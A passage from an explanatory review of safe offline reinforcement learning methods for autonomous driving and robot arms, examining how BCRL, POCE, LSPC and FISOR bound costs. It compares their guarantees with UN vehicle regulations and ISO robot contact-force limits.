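*Beyond Hard Constraints* proves that every policy that obeys the rule keeps its expected discounted cost within the limit, provided that some policy can meet the limit. The proof uses the exact values of *V*<sub>C</sub>* and *Q*<sub>C</sub>*, but in practice these are estimated by networks trained on the records. The practical version also doesn't check each action before the agent takes it. Instead, during training, it pairs every recorded action with random allowances at least as large as the action's estimated future cost, and relies on the policy to imitate these pairs. If an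 action's true minimum cost is 5 but the critic estimates 2, training can pair the action with an allowance of 3, which is too small.

BCRL still did well in MetaDrive. Averaged over three limits, its cost was within the limit in all nine tasks and was 0.81 times the limit overall. In the same comparison, LSPC exceeded the limit in seven of the nine tasks, though its own paper reports that it maintains safety. The difference may come from tuning or the choice of limits, and it is a reason to wait for independent tests before trusting either claim. The MetaDrive experiments used the version of BCRL that subtracts costs exactly. The proof for that version applies only if the world is predictable and the policy doesn't act at random, and real traffic isn't predictable.

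### Limiting the total and the worst step

Some driving rules concern totals and others concern single moments. Jiayi Guan and her or his co-authors on POCE give the example of a car that may exceed the speed limit briefly but not for long, and may never collide. They first tested whether a limit on the total takes care of single moments. A simple robot in PointGoal, another navigation task, met a total limit of 5, yet its step cost was above 0.6 in 10.5 per cent of cases and above 0.8 in 2.5 per cent. (These are probably shares of the steps that had some cost, since over all steps they would imply a much higher total.)

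POCE therefore sets both limits. To limit the cost of the worst step, it tracks the highest step cost so far and adds up the increases. If an episode's step costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7, the highest cost of any step. This turns a limit on the worst step into a limit on a sum, which existing algorithms can handle. During training, POCE raises reward while the estimated costs are within both limits, and otherwise lowers one of the costs.

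The result is less strict than the term "state-wise" suggests, because POCE limits the *expected* value of this sum. If nine episodes in ten have a worst step of 0.7 and the tenth has a worst step of 1, the average is 0.73, which satisfies a limit of 0.8. In task A, which has only one step, a limit of 0.3 on the expected worst step adds nothing to the limit on the total and still lets the car overtake 30 per cent of the time.

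POCE exceeded a per-step cost limit of 0.8 in 0.09 per cent of steps in PointGoal and 0.04 per cent in CarGoal, at most about half the rate of the best competing method. With a stricter limit of 0.4, the rates rose to 0.98 and 0.80 per cent, or eight to ten violations in an episode of 1,000 steps.

According to its theory, POCE won't seriously underestimate the cost of actions that the recorded behaviour supports. It uses another learned network to identify those actions. Removing the cautious cost estimates pushed the total cost over its limit and noticeably raised the rate of step violations, so the caution helps, but it cannot supply information about situations missing from the records.

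### New roads, objects and people

Every guarantee so far applies only to the environment where the data was recorded. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced LSPC, warns that a fixed dataset may not represent what an agent meets in the real world. LSPC learns to reproduce low-cost recorded actions and keeps the policy close to the most typical of them, but on a road unlike any in the records, an action can resemble safe recorded driving and still be wrong.

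The average also depends on how often each situation occurs, as with a limit pooled over tasks. If a car's cost averages 5 on ordinary roads and 60 on drives with roadworks, its overall average is 10.5 when one drive in ten includes roadworks. When four in ten do, the average rises to 27, which exceeds a limit of 25.

Feasibility methods avoid this problem because how often a state occurs doesn't affect whether it is feasible, but they depend on identifying feasible states correctly. FISOR's critic outputs a value for every state, including states unlike any in its training data, with no indication of which values are guesses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a small dataset could hurt performance, and suggest further training through interaction. For a car, interaction outside a simulator would reintroduce the risk that offline learning was supposed to remove.

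*Beyond Hard Constraints* includes a test built on real records of ships in the Singapore Strait. BCRL reached its destination in 88 per cent of trials and had a close-quarters rate of 0.26, against 0.30 for the recorded ships. The method with the lowest close-quarters rate, 0.11, never reached its destination. Even in a test built on real records, a safety score can therefore be misleading if one ignores whether the agent reached its destination.

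The largest omission from the costs in the arm and hand experiments is people. Those costs covered obstacles, furniture and the hand's own joints. A low cost measured among fixed obstacles does not show how a robot will respond when a person reaches into its path, steps back, or leans closer to see what it is doing.

### How rules express acceptable risk

Vehicle regulations do not allow a car a certain number of unsafe steps per trip. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, requires the system to cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. For some dangerous situations, such as another car cutting in, it compares the system with a model of an attentive human driver.

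The regulation is closer to FISOR's feasible region than to a cost limit. Both depend on whether a collision was still avoidable, and neither lets careful driving at other times offset a crash. The regulation determines what was avoidable using a stated model that an engineer can inspect and dispute, while FISOR relies on a network's estimate.

Regulators do use averages. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles mention, as an indicative figure, one death per ten million hours of operation. This is a limit on an average cost, but it counts only deaths and is measured per hour of operation. Benchmarks are far too short to test such a low rate. CDCP's 30 test drives per task total at most 50 minutes, whereas a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fleet meets the rate. That would take 1,000 vehicles more than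 three years of continuous driving.

Test driving alone can't show in advance that a car is safe, so regulators ask for other evidence. The UN's guidelines for assessing automated driving combine simulation, track tests and drives on public roads with an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes. The audit covers things that no cost total measures, such as how the company identifies hazards and what the car does when a sensor fails. The guidelines also include reports from vehicles already in use, which help catch problems the tests missed.

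Robot rules are more specific about harm. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. These limits cap the force and pressure on each part of the body. For example, when a robot traps a body part against something, it may press with up to 140 newtons on a hand but only 65 on a face.

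These limits account for how hard the contact is and which part of a person it affects, both of which a yes-or-no cost leaves out. They also apply to each contact separately, so nine gentle touches do not offset one at 300 newtons. A designer could bring a cost closer to the standard by dividing the measured force by the limit for that body part and forbidding any value above 1. POCE's worst-step constraint takes almost this form, but it would average each episode's worst contact across episodes.

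The standard applies to the whole installation, including the gripper and whatever it is holding, and calls for an assessment of the risks in the intended use. A blunt plastic box and a kitchen knife can press on a hand with the same force and do very different damage. Evidence that a multi-task policy is safe in one task therefore does not automatically apply to another. An arm that has safely moved boxes beside a person needs a new assessment before it picks up the knife, even if the policy, the cost function and the cost limit are unchanged.
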